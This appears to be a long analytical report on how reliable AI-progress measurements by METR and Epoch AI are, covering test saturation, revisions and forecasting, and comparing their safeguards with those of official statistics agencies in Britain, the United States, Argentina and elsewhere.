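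This can happen without bad faith. A researcher who has told colleagues to expect a result of 20 hours may look harder for errors in a result of 60 hours than in one of 22.

### When the test saturates or changes version

METR's staff gave only about a 60% chance that their own question would have a clear answer. The task suite had few tasks longer than eight hours, and they didn't know whether their efforts to extend it would succeed. Their other probabilities applied only if METR still published a comparable number.

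That condition is met more often when progress is slow, because models that improve quickly saturate a test sooner. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and METR can still report a horizon in 80% of the slow cases but only 40% of the fast ones. The overall chance of a clear answer is then 60%, as the staff estimated, but two-thirds of the clear answers come from slow cases. Someone who treats a market price or survey median for such a question as a forecast of AI progress will expect too little progress.

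Revised measurements can also reverse the answer to a forecasting question, even when no new model has come out. Version 1.1 of METR's suite raised Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon from just under five hours to just over, and a correction lowered Opus 4.6's from 14.5 hours to 12 within two weeks. Questions about the ECI have the same problem, since GPT-6 Astra's score was revised by three points.

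A question's writer can name one version of the test in advance. This protects the forecasters from later revisions but not from saturation. In May METR stopped vouching for version 1.1's results above 16 hours, so a question tied to that version would have lost its source with more than half the year left. The writer can instead accept whatever figure is current at the end, but then a change in method can decide the result. Manifold's question on the ECI works this way, with some discretion for the person who settles it.

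Questions about growth would be safer than questions about thresholds. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times change horizons far more than doubling times, so a question about whether the record will pass 32 hours depends on the less reliable quantity. A question about the doubling time would have to specify the models and the starting date in advance, because METR's own figures vary widely with that date.

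Cotra doubts that very long horizons will mean the same thing as short ones. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split between people, but a team can divide a year-long solo project into pieces lasting a few weeks. An AI system that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing others. Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need to finish it. Team time and solo time are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours. Beyond that they may diverge, and horizons measured in solo time could rise sharply without a matching change in what AI can do.

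### Converting index scores into hours

When METR has not tested a model, forecasters sometimes estimate its horizon from its ECI score, using a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon against ECI for models that have both. The record ECI score has recently risen about 14 points a year, and horizons have doubled about every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year. One doubling therefore corresponds to about five ECI points, and a three-point revision like Astra's changes the estimated horizon by about half.

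One forecaster tried a version of this with eight models in February 2026, before METR had published a result for Opus 4.6. The fit gave Opus 4.6 a high estimate, mainly because of one strong score on a set of abstract puzzles. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had chosen to publish flattering results and lowered the estimate to 8.7 hours. METR's estimate was 14.5 hours at first and later 12. Meanwhile, Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its scores changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks so much that Opus 4.6 fell behind a rival it had led. The conversion can estimate a horizon to within roughly a factor of two, but small gaps between models mean little.

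### Naam's comparison with company data

The strongest evidence against extrapolating METR's chart to ordinary work appeared the day after METR's November update. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At 80% success, the chart implied horizons of about nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, but the horizons in the data were 16 minutes and 9 minutes, a gap of 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The *AI 2027* scenario was further off, with ratios of 111 and 114.

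The ratio depends on which models are compared. The figures of 33 and 41 use the same models on both sides. When Naam instead used the best model available on 1 September, the estimated horizon was 26.7 hours and the ratios rose to 133 and 177.

Errors in the conversion can't explain a gap of this size. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 25 ECI points, which is more than the distance between GPT-5 and the best models of November 2026. The 80% curve may explain more of the gap. Moss argued from METR's data that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. If so, the remaining gap is only about three- or fourfold.

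The OpenAI data come from the company's report *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how coding agents affect its research. According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without help in October completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks estimated at four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's formula to these two bands, each placed at its logarithmic midpoint, gives the following horizons.

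| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October 80% horizon matches Naam's figure of 16 minutes. But that is far shorter than any task in the two bands, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The 50% horizon is more reliable because it lies inside the shorter band. It is still only about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours that METR's update suggests for GPT-6 Astra, so the gap is real at both success rates.

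Naam argues that the gap is widening quickly, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October. But on the figures above, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly more slowly than METR's trend. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents, so neither growth rate reflects ability alone. If researchers handed over harder work as the models improved, ability grew faster than the table suggests.

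Naam added answers to three objections, including that the ECI might be the wrong measure and that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The post uses little or no data from Anthropic, so Anthropic could still be far ahead, though it would need an enormous lead to close a 33-fold gap. Naam says Anthropic has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI's figures, and he called the company's redaction of METR's study irresponsible.

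The remaining objection was that some real tasks are impossible, which could matter a great deal at the 80% success level. Suppose 15% of employees' requests will fail however short they are, because the request is unclear or the idea doesn't work. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent then has to complete 94% of the possible tasks, which raises the required odds of success from four to one to 16 to one. If the slope of METR's curve is 1, the 80% horizon falls from a quarter of the 50% horizon for possible tasks to a sixteenth. The measured 50% horizon shrinks by only about 30%. A constant share of impossible requests would therefore make AI look much worse at 80% than at 50%, even if the length of the possible tasks it can handle stayed the same.

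OpenAI's figures also count only work done without human intervention. A researcher who gives an agent a hint after ten minutes may save an hour, but the task no longer counts as unassisted. Success depends as much on the type of work as on its length. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

METR had warned of differences this large. It reported in January that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam's comparison is more damaging because it concerns software and research at AI companies, the kind of work METR's suite is supposed to represent. It gives forecasters good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as the ability to do a week of an employee's work, but much less reason to doubt that the length of real tasks AI can complete is growing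 exponentially.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts

The AI Futures Project has relied on METR's results more openly than any other forecasting group. Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling the graph the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

In their April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates after METR released version 1.1 and new results. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, changed his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months, and his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three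 years to one year.

Of the two changes, only the faster doubling time is based on METR's data. The lower requirement for an automated coder is Kokotajlo's opinion, which changed because of Opus 4.6's impressive performance. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, and reaching a working year from there takes nearly 11 doublings. In a plain exponential forecast, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about 9 months and the faster doubling by another 16, so roughly a third of the shift comes from Kokotajlo's change of opinion.

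By August the group wanted a different basis for its model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Like Kwa, they objected that the dates depended heavily on whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially. They added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers, and preferred the second. Their dates became only slightly earlier.

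Less than three months later, METR's study inside Anthropic changed the forecasts far more. METR's two main estimates were that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI was responsible for 80% of the speed-up. From these, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Two simple ways of splitting the doubling between AI and other causes give about that number (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74, and 2 divided by 1.2 is 1.67). In August, even the group's most aggressive model run had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

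Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. With such a system, a company would do better with no human researchers than with the world's best researchers and no AI. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
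| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, since most of them rely on what METR or Anthropic reported about one company. At the low end of METR's range for the overall pace, AI's speed-up would be only about 1.2-fold. The August model's error would then be much smaller, and there would be much less reason for the new dates.

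Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam found the same scenario more than 100 times too optimistic about the length of real tasks AI can complete. Both can be right, because AI can speed up research a great deal while failing half of the two-hour tasks it attempts alone, provided that people notice the failures quickly and fix them easily. But the two results can't both test the same forecast, and the one that influenced the AI Futures Project is harder to check. Anyone can look up a published time horizon and score a forecast against it. The 1.7-fold figure rests on METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic mostly withheld, so outsiders have to rely on METR's estimate to work out how far off the August model was.

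## Keeping data and forecasts apart in official statistics

Governments had forecasters with a stake in the data long before AI forecasting groups did. A finance ministry that has planned its budget around 3% growth has reason to dislike a report of 1%. If it controls the statisticians, it can press them to change a method or postpone a release. Even seeing the figure a day early lets it prepare a flattering explanation, and anyone it tells can trade on the information. Many countries therefore keep statistics and forecasts in separate organisations and have rules on when and how statisticians publish. These rules may matter more than the separation.

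The UN Statistical Commission adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under these principles, statistical agencies should publish impartially, choose their methods on professional grounds and explain those methods, and they may correct people who misuse the figures. None of the ten principles forbids agencies to make forecasts. The principles have no means of enforcement, so protection in practice depends on national laws and habits.

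### Britain's statistics board and budget forecaster

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) produces Britain's figures for growth, inflation and employment. It is part of the UK Statistics Authority, a board that the UK Parliament's *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* set up at arm's length from ministers. A minister appoints most of the board's outside members but can dismiss them only for listed reasons, such as misconduct or long absence. The outside members choose a Head of Assessment, who leads the checking of statistics against a published code of practice, so the people who compile a figure don't certify it.

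The Act has a special rule for the retail prices index, because the payments on some government bonds rise with it. Before changing how it calculates the index, the board must ask the Bank of England whether the change would seriously harm bondholders. If the Bank thinks so, the board needs the consent of the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister. The rule addresses the risk that a new method will cost people money if they relied on the old one. Oddly, it leaves the decision to the minister whose department would save money from the change.

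The Treasury made the government's economic forecasts until 2010, when the government created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to make them instead. The OBR publishes a log of its contacts with the Chancellor, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025).

The OBR still depends on ONS data. In 2017 it needed the latest growth figures for a forecast due on 8 March. At its request, the ONS brought the release forward by a day, to 22 February, and planned to show the data early to a few OBR staff. It would have looked bad if people had found out later that a forecaster had changed the release date of the data it uses, but the OBR and the ONS announced the change in advance and published their letters about it.

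### The end of routine early access

The 2007 Act kept one subject, access to official figures before publication, out of the code of practice and left ministers to make the rules on it. Those rules allowed the ONS to show figures to officials a day early but didn't require it to.

The list of people with early access grew. According to The Conversation, the list for the labour-market figures had 114 names on one day in 2017. John Pullinger, the National Statistician, tightened the arrangements that March. In June he wrote in *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS* (Pullinger, 2017) that the changes weren't working and that the harm early access did to public trust probably outweighed its benefit. Routine early access to ONS figures stopped on 1 July.

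This let economists test whether early access had mattered. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, studied the pound-dollar exchange rate around the release of ten British statistics between 2012 and 2019. Until mid-2017, in the half-hour before the ONS published retail sales, inflation and industrial production, the pound tended to move in the direction implied by the coming figures. On average, 42% of the total price move came before publication. After the ONS ended early access, the movement before its market-moving releases fell by about 94%.

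Traders can also anticipate a figure by forecasting it well, but they would not all have lost that skill in July 2017. The pound also showed no early movement before two business surveys from a private company, which officials had never seen in advance. The later period covers only about 30 releases of each statistic, but this is still strong evidence that people had been trading on leaked figures.

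The ONS still grants exceptions and lists them in a public log, which has about 45 entries from July 2017 to March 2026. Nearly two-thirds involve the Bank of England or the OBR, Britain's main official forecasters. In 2023, for example, the OBR got a set of national accounts 46 hours early. Pullinger's decision covered only the ONS, and the Treasury still gives selected officials early access to its own spending statistics (HM Treasury, 2026).

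### The United States and Directive No. 3

In the United States, many agencies produce official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) covers jobs and prices, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates growth. The White House produces the forecasts for the president's budget, with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) playing a leading part. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes separate forecasts for Congress, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, makes its own.

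OMB also writes the publication rules for the statistical agencies, although it is one of the forecasters. Its main set of rules, Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, grew out of a 1971 dispute. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive 4* reports that the Nixon administration drew wide criticism that year for the way it described unemployment figures as they came out. Directive No. 3 now covers 36 economic statistics, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. Most of its current rules date from OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985).

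| Rule | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Publish the coming year's release dates in advance | Delaying bad news or rushing out good news |
| Announce a new method at least three reports ahead, for monthly and quarterly figures | Switching to a method because its results look better |
| Publish routine revisions only on the regular schedule | Timing a revision for effect |
| Correct the bias if revisions keep going in the same direction | Issuing first estimates that are habitually too rosy |
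| Evaluate each statistic every three years | Letting accuracy decline unnoticed |
| Officials outside the agency wait before commenting | Confusing the figure with the government's account of it |

The waiting period was originally an hour. OMB's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) cut it to 30 minutes, although none of the 12 public comments supported the change. OMB argued that markets take in most new figures within seconds and that politicians outside the executive branch start commenting immediately.

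Agencies mostly release data on schedule. Out of more than 3,700 releases in ten years, OMB knew of five that were unexpectedly late by half an hour or more. Agencies have also released data early. *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026) reported that the BLS published some inflation and employment data at the wrong times in 2024, and that its inspector general later called for more safeguards.

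Early access is the weaker part of the American system. The directive gives the president the figures as soon as they are ready, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. White House economists receive the monthly jobs figures the afternoon before release and sign confidentiality agreements. On the evening of 8 January 2026, about 12 hours before the release, President Trump posted a chart that included the new figures. CBS News confirmed this in *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday* by matching the chart's totals with the official report.

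Trump told reporters that he posts things when people give them to him. The law allows fines and jail for early disclosure, but earlier offenders had usually received only light punishment, as Erica Groshen, who once led the BLS, explained in AM 920 The Answer's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures*. By contrast, the OBR's chair had resigned the previous month, five days after his office accidentally released its budget forecast early.

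### Optimism in official budget forecasts

The best-known evidence for independent forecasting is Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), which compared government forecasts in 33 countries with actual outcomes. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so over longer periods.

| Years ahead | Budget balance too high by (% of GDP) | Growth too high by (percentage points) |
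|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Errors normally grow as forecasts look further ahead, but honest errors should roughly cancel out. Frankel thinks greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Forecasts were also more optimistic in booms, when officials assumed the growth would last, and in slumps, when they assumed a quick recovery.

Deficit limits seem to have made this worse. Euro area members had to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and governments could meet the limit in their forecasts by predicting more growth. When a member's output was 2% above trend, its budget forecast for two years ahead tended to be too optimistic by an extra 1% of GDP. Attaching a target to a number gives people a reason to distort the number, whichever organisation produces it.

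Frankel's remedy is to copy Chile, where panels of outside experts judge how far the economy is from its trend and what copper, the main export, will be worth in the medium term. Chile's budget forecasts were slightly too pessimistic on average. But that average covers 1977 to 2009, and about two-thirds of that period came before Chile adopted this system in 2000, so it can't show what the panels achieved. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa also made cautious budget forecasts on average.

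American experience gives some further support. Frankel cites a study that found OMB's forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment less accurate than those of the CBO and the Federal Reserve. He also warns that politicians can manipulate an independent forecaster. Congress has passed tax cuts with expiry dates it did not intend to keep, which forced the CBO to forecast a smaller loss of revenue.

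All this evidence concerns who should make forecasts, and it shows that people who benefit from an optimistic forecast tend to produce one. It doesn't show that a statistics office's data get worse when the office also forecasts, since the governments in the study were mostly forecasting figures that other officials compiled.

### Argentina's inflation figures

In January 2007, Argentina's government intervened in the national statistics institute, INDEC, and removed senior staff. Official inflation figures were suspiciously low afterward.

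*Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) compared official inflation figures with prices collected from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. The online prices approximated official inflation well in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina they showed inflation nearly three times the official rate. Supermarket prices cover only part of what people buy, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap, since they worked well in the other four countries.

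The government also pressured people who published rival figures. GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* describes letters giving more than half a dozen consultancies 48 hours to explain their methods or face fines. The replies were reviewed by INDEC, whose figures the consultancies were disputing. For 2013, INDEC reported inflation of 10.9%, while private analysts put the rate above 28%. INDEC suspended the index in December 2015. To build a continuous record in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*, Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016) had to combine official figures up to 2007 with online prices after that.

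The problem was political control of the statisticians. INDEC's job was to measure inflation, and moving forecasters to another building would have changed nothing.

A milder dispute followed in February 2026. INDEC was about to introduce a new index that gave more weight to services such as electricity, whose prices were rising as the government cut subsidies. Fortune (2026) reported that, the week before the new index was due to be used, officials decided to keep the old one. INDEC's head resigned, and the government denied interfering. There is no sign that anyone falsified the figures this time, and postponing a new method can be reasonable. But when officials made the decision, economists already expected the new method to show higher inflation. A rule like the one in Directive No. 3, which requires notice of a change, might not have stopped officials from cancelling one.

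### The dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the BLS reported weak hiring for July and sharply cut its estimates for the previous two months. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day and claimed the numbers were rigged. His administration has never produced evidence of this.

Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to estimate the cost of the lost trust. An index of economic policy uncertainty, based on counts of newspaper articles, rose between the week before the dismissal and the week after. Using earlier research on how uncertainty affects the economy, they calculated that this rise implied about $20 billion in lost output, compared with the BLS's annual budget of $704 million.

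The four economists acknowledge that their estimate is rough. A bad jobs report and new tariffs came in the same days, and both could have raised uncertainty without the dismissal. A simple comparison of two weeks can't separate the causes. One of the economists, Groshen, used to run the agency. The study measures the cost of doubt about the data, which can arise even when the data are sound.

The data seem to have remained sound. The BLS later reported job losses in some months, and in August 2026 it announced the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. A few hours later the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist from inside the agency, as the new commissioner. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that he promised to be the BLS's only political appointee. He also told senators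 that career staff would approve any change of method and that the agency would publish the supporting research in advance.

Replacing one person at the top gives little influence over career staff who compile figures on a fixed schedule. That safeguard could weaken, because the administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy, and Groshen fears that statisticians will be among them.

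Lack of money has done more visible damage, which a release calendar can't prevent. More than a third of the BLS's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and the agency had already cut the number of prices it samples to measure inflation. During a 43-day government shutdown, it could not collect the data for October's unemployment rate, so that series has its first gap.

### Agencies that produce both data and forecasts

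France's statistics institute, INSEE, is part of the economy ministry, but a 2008 law guarantees its professional independence and created an outside authority to oversee official statistics. INSEE calculates growth and inflation and also forecasts them a few quarters ahead, so readers soon find out how good each forecast was. It announces its release dates in advance, and its economic reports review the errors in its previous forecast.

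INSEE's forecasts also don't determine how much the government can spend. Economists in another part of the ministry make the budget forecast, and an independent council reviews it. France has not gone as far as Britain on equal access. A 2020 list cited by Kurov and colleagues includes it among the countries that still show some figures to officials early.

Statistics Norway forecasts several years ahead, and the finance ministry uses its economic models. This led to conflict in 2017, when the agency's director, Christine Meyer, planned to reorganise its research department. The finance minister lost confidence in her and she resigned. The dispute was about research and involved no claim that the agency had distorted its statistics. But because the ministry needed the models, it had an interest in how the agency arranged its staff, which it would not have had if the agency only produced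 statistics. Norway passed a new statistics law in 2019 that sets out the agency's independence.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) may be the clearest case. It reports how much oil and gas the country holds in storage and also publishes monthly forecasts of energy prices and long-term projections. Traders watch both. The law that created the Department of Energy in 1977 lets the EIA's head publish without approval from any other official. The EIA also compares its past projections with what happened, so outsiders can check for persistent bias.

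OMB lists the EIA among the agencies that produce statistics under Directive No. 3, so the directive's calendar, notice period for new methods and revision rules apply to the EIA. The Federal Reserve is on the same list because it measures industrial production, and it also forecasts the economy. Even the BLS publishes ten-year projections of employment. Combining measurement and forecasting is therefore fairly common in official statistics, and the two are less strictly separated than the division between the ONS and the OBR suggests.

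These examples don't prove that combining data collection and forecasting is harmless. They come from rich democracies with a free press and well-established statistical services, where the data would probably be good whether or not the same agency also made forecasts. A better test would compare the accuracy of one agency's data before and after it started forecasting.

### Which rules protect the data

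Equal access has the strongest direct evidence, because the ONS changed that one rule while its organisation and statistics stayed much the same. The rule addresses unfair advantage, but it would not stop a false figure from reaching everyone at once.

Fixed calendars and advance notice of new methods protect the figures mainly because outsiders can see when somebody breaks the rules. Anyone can notice a late report, but it is much harder to notice that a statistician has chosen the more convenient of two defensible assumptions. Publishing the methods helps only if other people have the means to check them. Cavallo could challenge INDEC because shops display their prices, but no outsider could have repeated a national employment survey in the same way.

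Anyone who both measures and forecasts may be tempted to check surprising results more carefully than expected ones, and the rules on revisions address this. Directive No. 3 requires an agency to correct the bias if its revisions keep going in the same direction, whatever the cause and without proof of motive.

All of these rules depend on statisticians who can't easily be fired for the results. INDEC was respected before the government removed its senior staff. The president removed only the commissioner of the BLS, and the career staff kept working.

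Separate organisations matter most for forecasts, because data rules such as release calendars and revision policies can't stop a finance minister from assuming that a boom will last. Chile gave the job of judging this to people who didn't have to fund the minister's promises.

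## Safeguards at Epoch AI and METR compared with official statistics

Epoch AI and METR follow some of the rules that protect official statistics, although no law requires them to. Both publish much of their data and admit mistakes. But neither has a fixed release calendar, and some people at METR both measure AI progress and forecast it.

| Safeguard | Official statistics (Britain and US) | Epoch AI | METR |
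|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Government | Mostly one foundation, plus contracts with AI companies and others | Donors and a small EU contract, plus free model use from AI companies |
| Staff conflicts | Job protections, and penalties for leaks | Names sponsors, but owns AI shares | Written policy, and disclosure of remaining conflicts |
| Early access | Logged exceptions at the ONS; the president and advisers in the US | OpenAI has most FrontierMath problems, and some clients get private reports | Internal limits on who knows what, but companies see some reports first |
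| Release calendar | Dates announced well ahead | No fixed dates | No fixed dates, and no promise to test every model |
| Methods and data | Public methods, confidential survey answers | Public index code and most test records, private FrontierMath problems | Public analysis code and results, mostly private tasks |
| Revisions | In the US, a regular schedule and notice of new methods | Changelogs, but index scores can move with any new data | Dated log, with the old version still online |
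| Outside checking | In Britain, a separate Head of Assessment | Outsiders can check the public records | Outsiders have reanalysed the public data |
| Data and forecasts | Separate bodies in Britain, but some US agencies do both | One organisation | One organisation, and some of the same people |

### Funding

Nearly all of Epoch AI's donated money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which supplied $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in gifts with stated amounts in Epoch AI's *Our funding*. A statistics office also depends on one funder, the government, which may care even more about the results. But British law limits what ministers can do to statisticians whose figures they dislike, whereas Coefficient Giving could decline to renew a grant.

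Epoch AI also names the companies and agencies it works for, but it doesn't disclose what they pay. It may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The entries for 2026 include a test of a Google DeepMind mathematics system on FrontierMath. Two other entries cover work with OpenAI on a verifier for Open Problems and a "FrontierMath Data Audit". If that audit led to the June correction, OpenAI helped correct a test on which its own models compete. The corrections could still all be right, but the entry doesn't describe what OpenAI did.

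Epoch AI repeats its 2025 promise to disclose industry sponsorship and data access. Before it accepts a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything publishable, but it treats this as one consideration among several, not a fixed rule. A similar list it published in June 2025 did not include the question. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, is stricter. In *We are committed to transparency*, it limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its revenue and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It also promises to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from consulting for these companies. Epoch AI could disclose its own share without giving up any work.

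Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means Epoch AI profits when investors become more excited about AI, and its own charts could add to that excitement.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it a lot of free model use for research and engineering as well as tests. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, listed this among the group's conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. At that time METR also accepted donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can no longer accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. A developer could still make METR's work much more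 expensive by ending its free access.

Some evaluators think companies should pay for tests. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation. A contract with fixed terms might make a tester more secure than a gift the company can stop at any time. But it would also give the tester a reason to keep the company happy as a customer. Outsiders can also check that METR takes no payments more easily than they can check that a paying customer had no influence.

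### Staff ties and Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu, the Epoch AI associate director who had responded to criticism of the FrontierMath contract in January 2025, left that April to found Mechanize. The company sells AI developers training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks. Three other Epoch AI employees left with him.

*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) described the angry reaction to Mechanize, whose stated goal was the full automation of all work. Some critics complained that philanthropic money had paid for research that the founders were turning into a business. Others feared for Epoch AI's reputation. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) reported that one of Epoch AI's directors had posted a sarcastic comment.

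Jaime Sevilla replied for Epoch AI that June. He wrote that the group is "not a company incubator", that its staff disagree about AI, and that some will naturally leave to act on their beliefs. He pointed out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. He also said the group might negotiate a deal at a fair price with staff who want to make money from work they did at Epoch AI.

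Sevilla made clear in reply that Epoch AI did not set out to create Mechanize, but did not address the incentive for staff. People who build hard tests learn what AI companies can't yet train their models to do, and a seller of training environments can use that knowledge. An employee who hopes to sell to those companies later may also avoid embarrassing them now. There is no evidence that any of the four did this. Epoch AI could require departing staff to wait before selling to companies whose models they had tested, but this would make hiring harder.

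METR has ties to developers too. In 2025 it hired the economist Tom Cunningham, whose previous job was at OpenAI. Barnes said METR needs people who might otherwise work at AI companies and has to compete with those companies' rapidly rising pay. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies, as it did for a team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic.

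### Early access, release dates and revisions

Neither group can give everyone equal access to results the way the ONS does, because a developer can run public tests on its own model months before release. The groups can only control who sees the information they hold themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's staff. The policy covers funding, relationships with AI companies, and access to unreleased models.

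Epoch AI sells some clients short private reports, although it has published the data it collected for them. Its clients include two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, which could profit from learning about a trend before other investors. Nothing suggests that either firm saw a benchmark result early. A public log of early access, like the one the UK's Office for National Statistics keeps, would let readers check this.

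METR publishes time horizons at varying intervals after a model's release, such as 25 days for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55 days for GPT-5.2. When a result is missing, outsiders can't tell whether METR never tested the model, is still checking the runs, or doesn't trust the estimate.

METR lists 17 dated updates to its results between March 2025 and May 2026. The entry for the curve-fitting mistake is a single line without the old or new values, which METR gives elsewhere. The log has no entry for the change of task suite in January 2026, though readers can switch between the two versions of the chart. A table of each model's first and current estimates would show whether METR's revisions consistently go in one direction, a pattern that American statistical agencies have to correct in their own estimates. Epoch AI needs such a table even more, because adding new scores can change its estimates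 for every model on its index.

### Staff who both measure and forecast

Thomas Kwa and Ben West led METR's time-horizon project, their colleague David Rein says in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Kwa later wrote the forecast of 99% automation of AI research, and Rein suggested a narrower range for one of its parameters. METR has also hired experienced forecasters, including Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt.

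METR labels this kind of forecast as less official than its main research. METR's *Notes* describes the section containing Kwa's forecast as "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". But the same section also explains the time horizon's limits and how the choice of curve affects it, which anyone using the data needs to know. The label therefore marks work as rough without distinguishing forecasts from data.

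Individual disclaimers are clearer. In July 2026, four months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Kwa argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that coding agents had probably more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. He warned that this was his own opinion, that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. Readers therefore knew how much the claim had been checked, and that a METR researcher had taken a public position on a question closely related to the one METR was about to study.

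METR has published results that conflicted with its staff's expectations. In a 2025 trial it found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools, although many of its researchers thought AI was already impressive and improving fast. The team considered emphasising a safer finding, that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, but put the slowdown in the title of the main chart because they had measured it and were confident in the measurement (METR, 2025). In March 2026 METR also reported that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. Two cases can't rule out subtler bias, but they show that METR publishes evidence against rapid progress.

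### Where the comparison breaks down

Statistics offices can often require companies to answer surveys, so a firm that dislikes an inflation figure still has to report its prices. No law compels AI developers to supply METR or Epoch AI with data, and a tester that annoys a developer may lose access to data. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, describes the group's early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and says that outside evaluators should have formal commitments of access. METR later got a formal agreement for its study inside Anthropic, but the company could still refuse requests and remove evidence from the report.

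Testers also can't always redo old measurements. When METR introduced version 1.1 of its suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. A statistics office, by contrast, can usually apply a new method to the survey answers it has kept.

A statistics office hides individual answers but publishes its questions, so anyone can criticise a badly worded one. AI testers have to hide many of their questions, and even describing them can reveal too much. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR publishes the topic of every task, so a developer could train for those topics. A higher benchmark score can win an AI company customers, whereas shops gain nothing by changing their prices to suit an inflation index.

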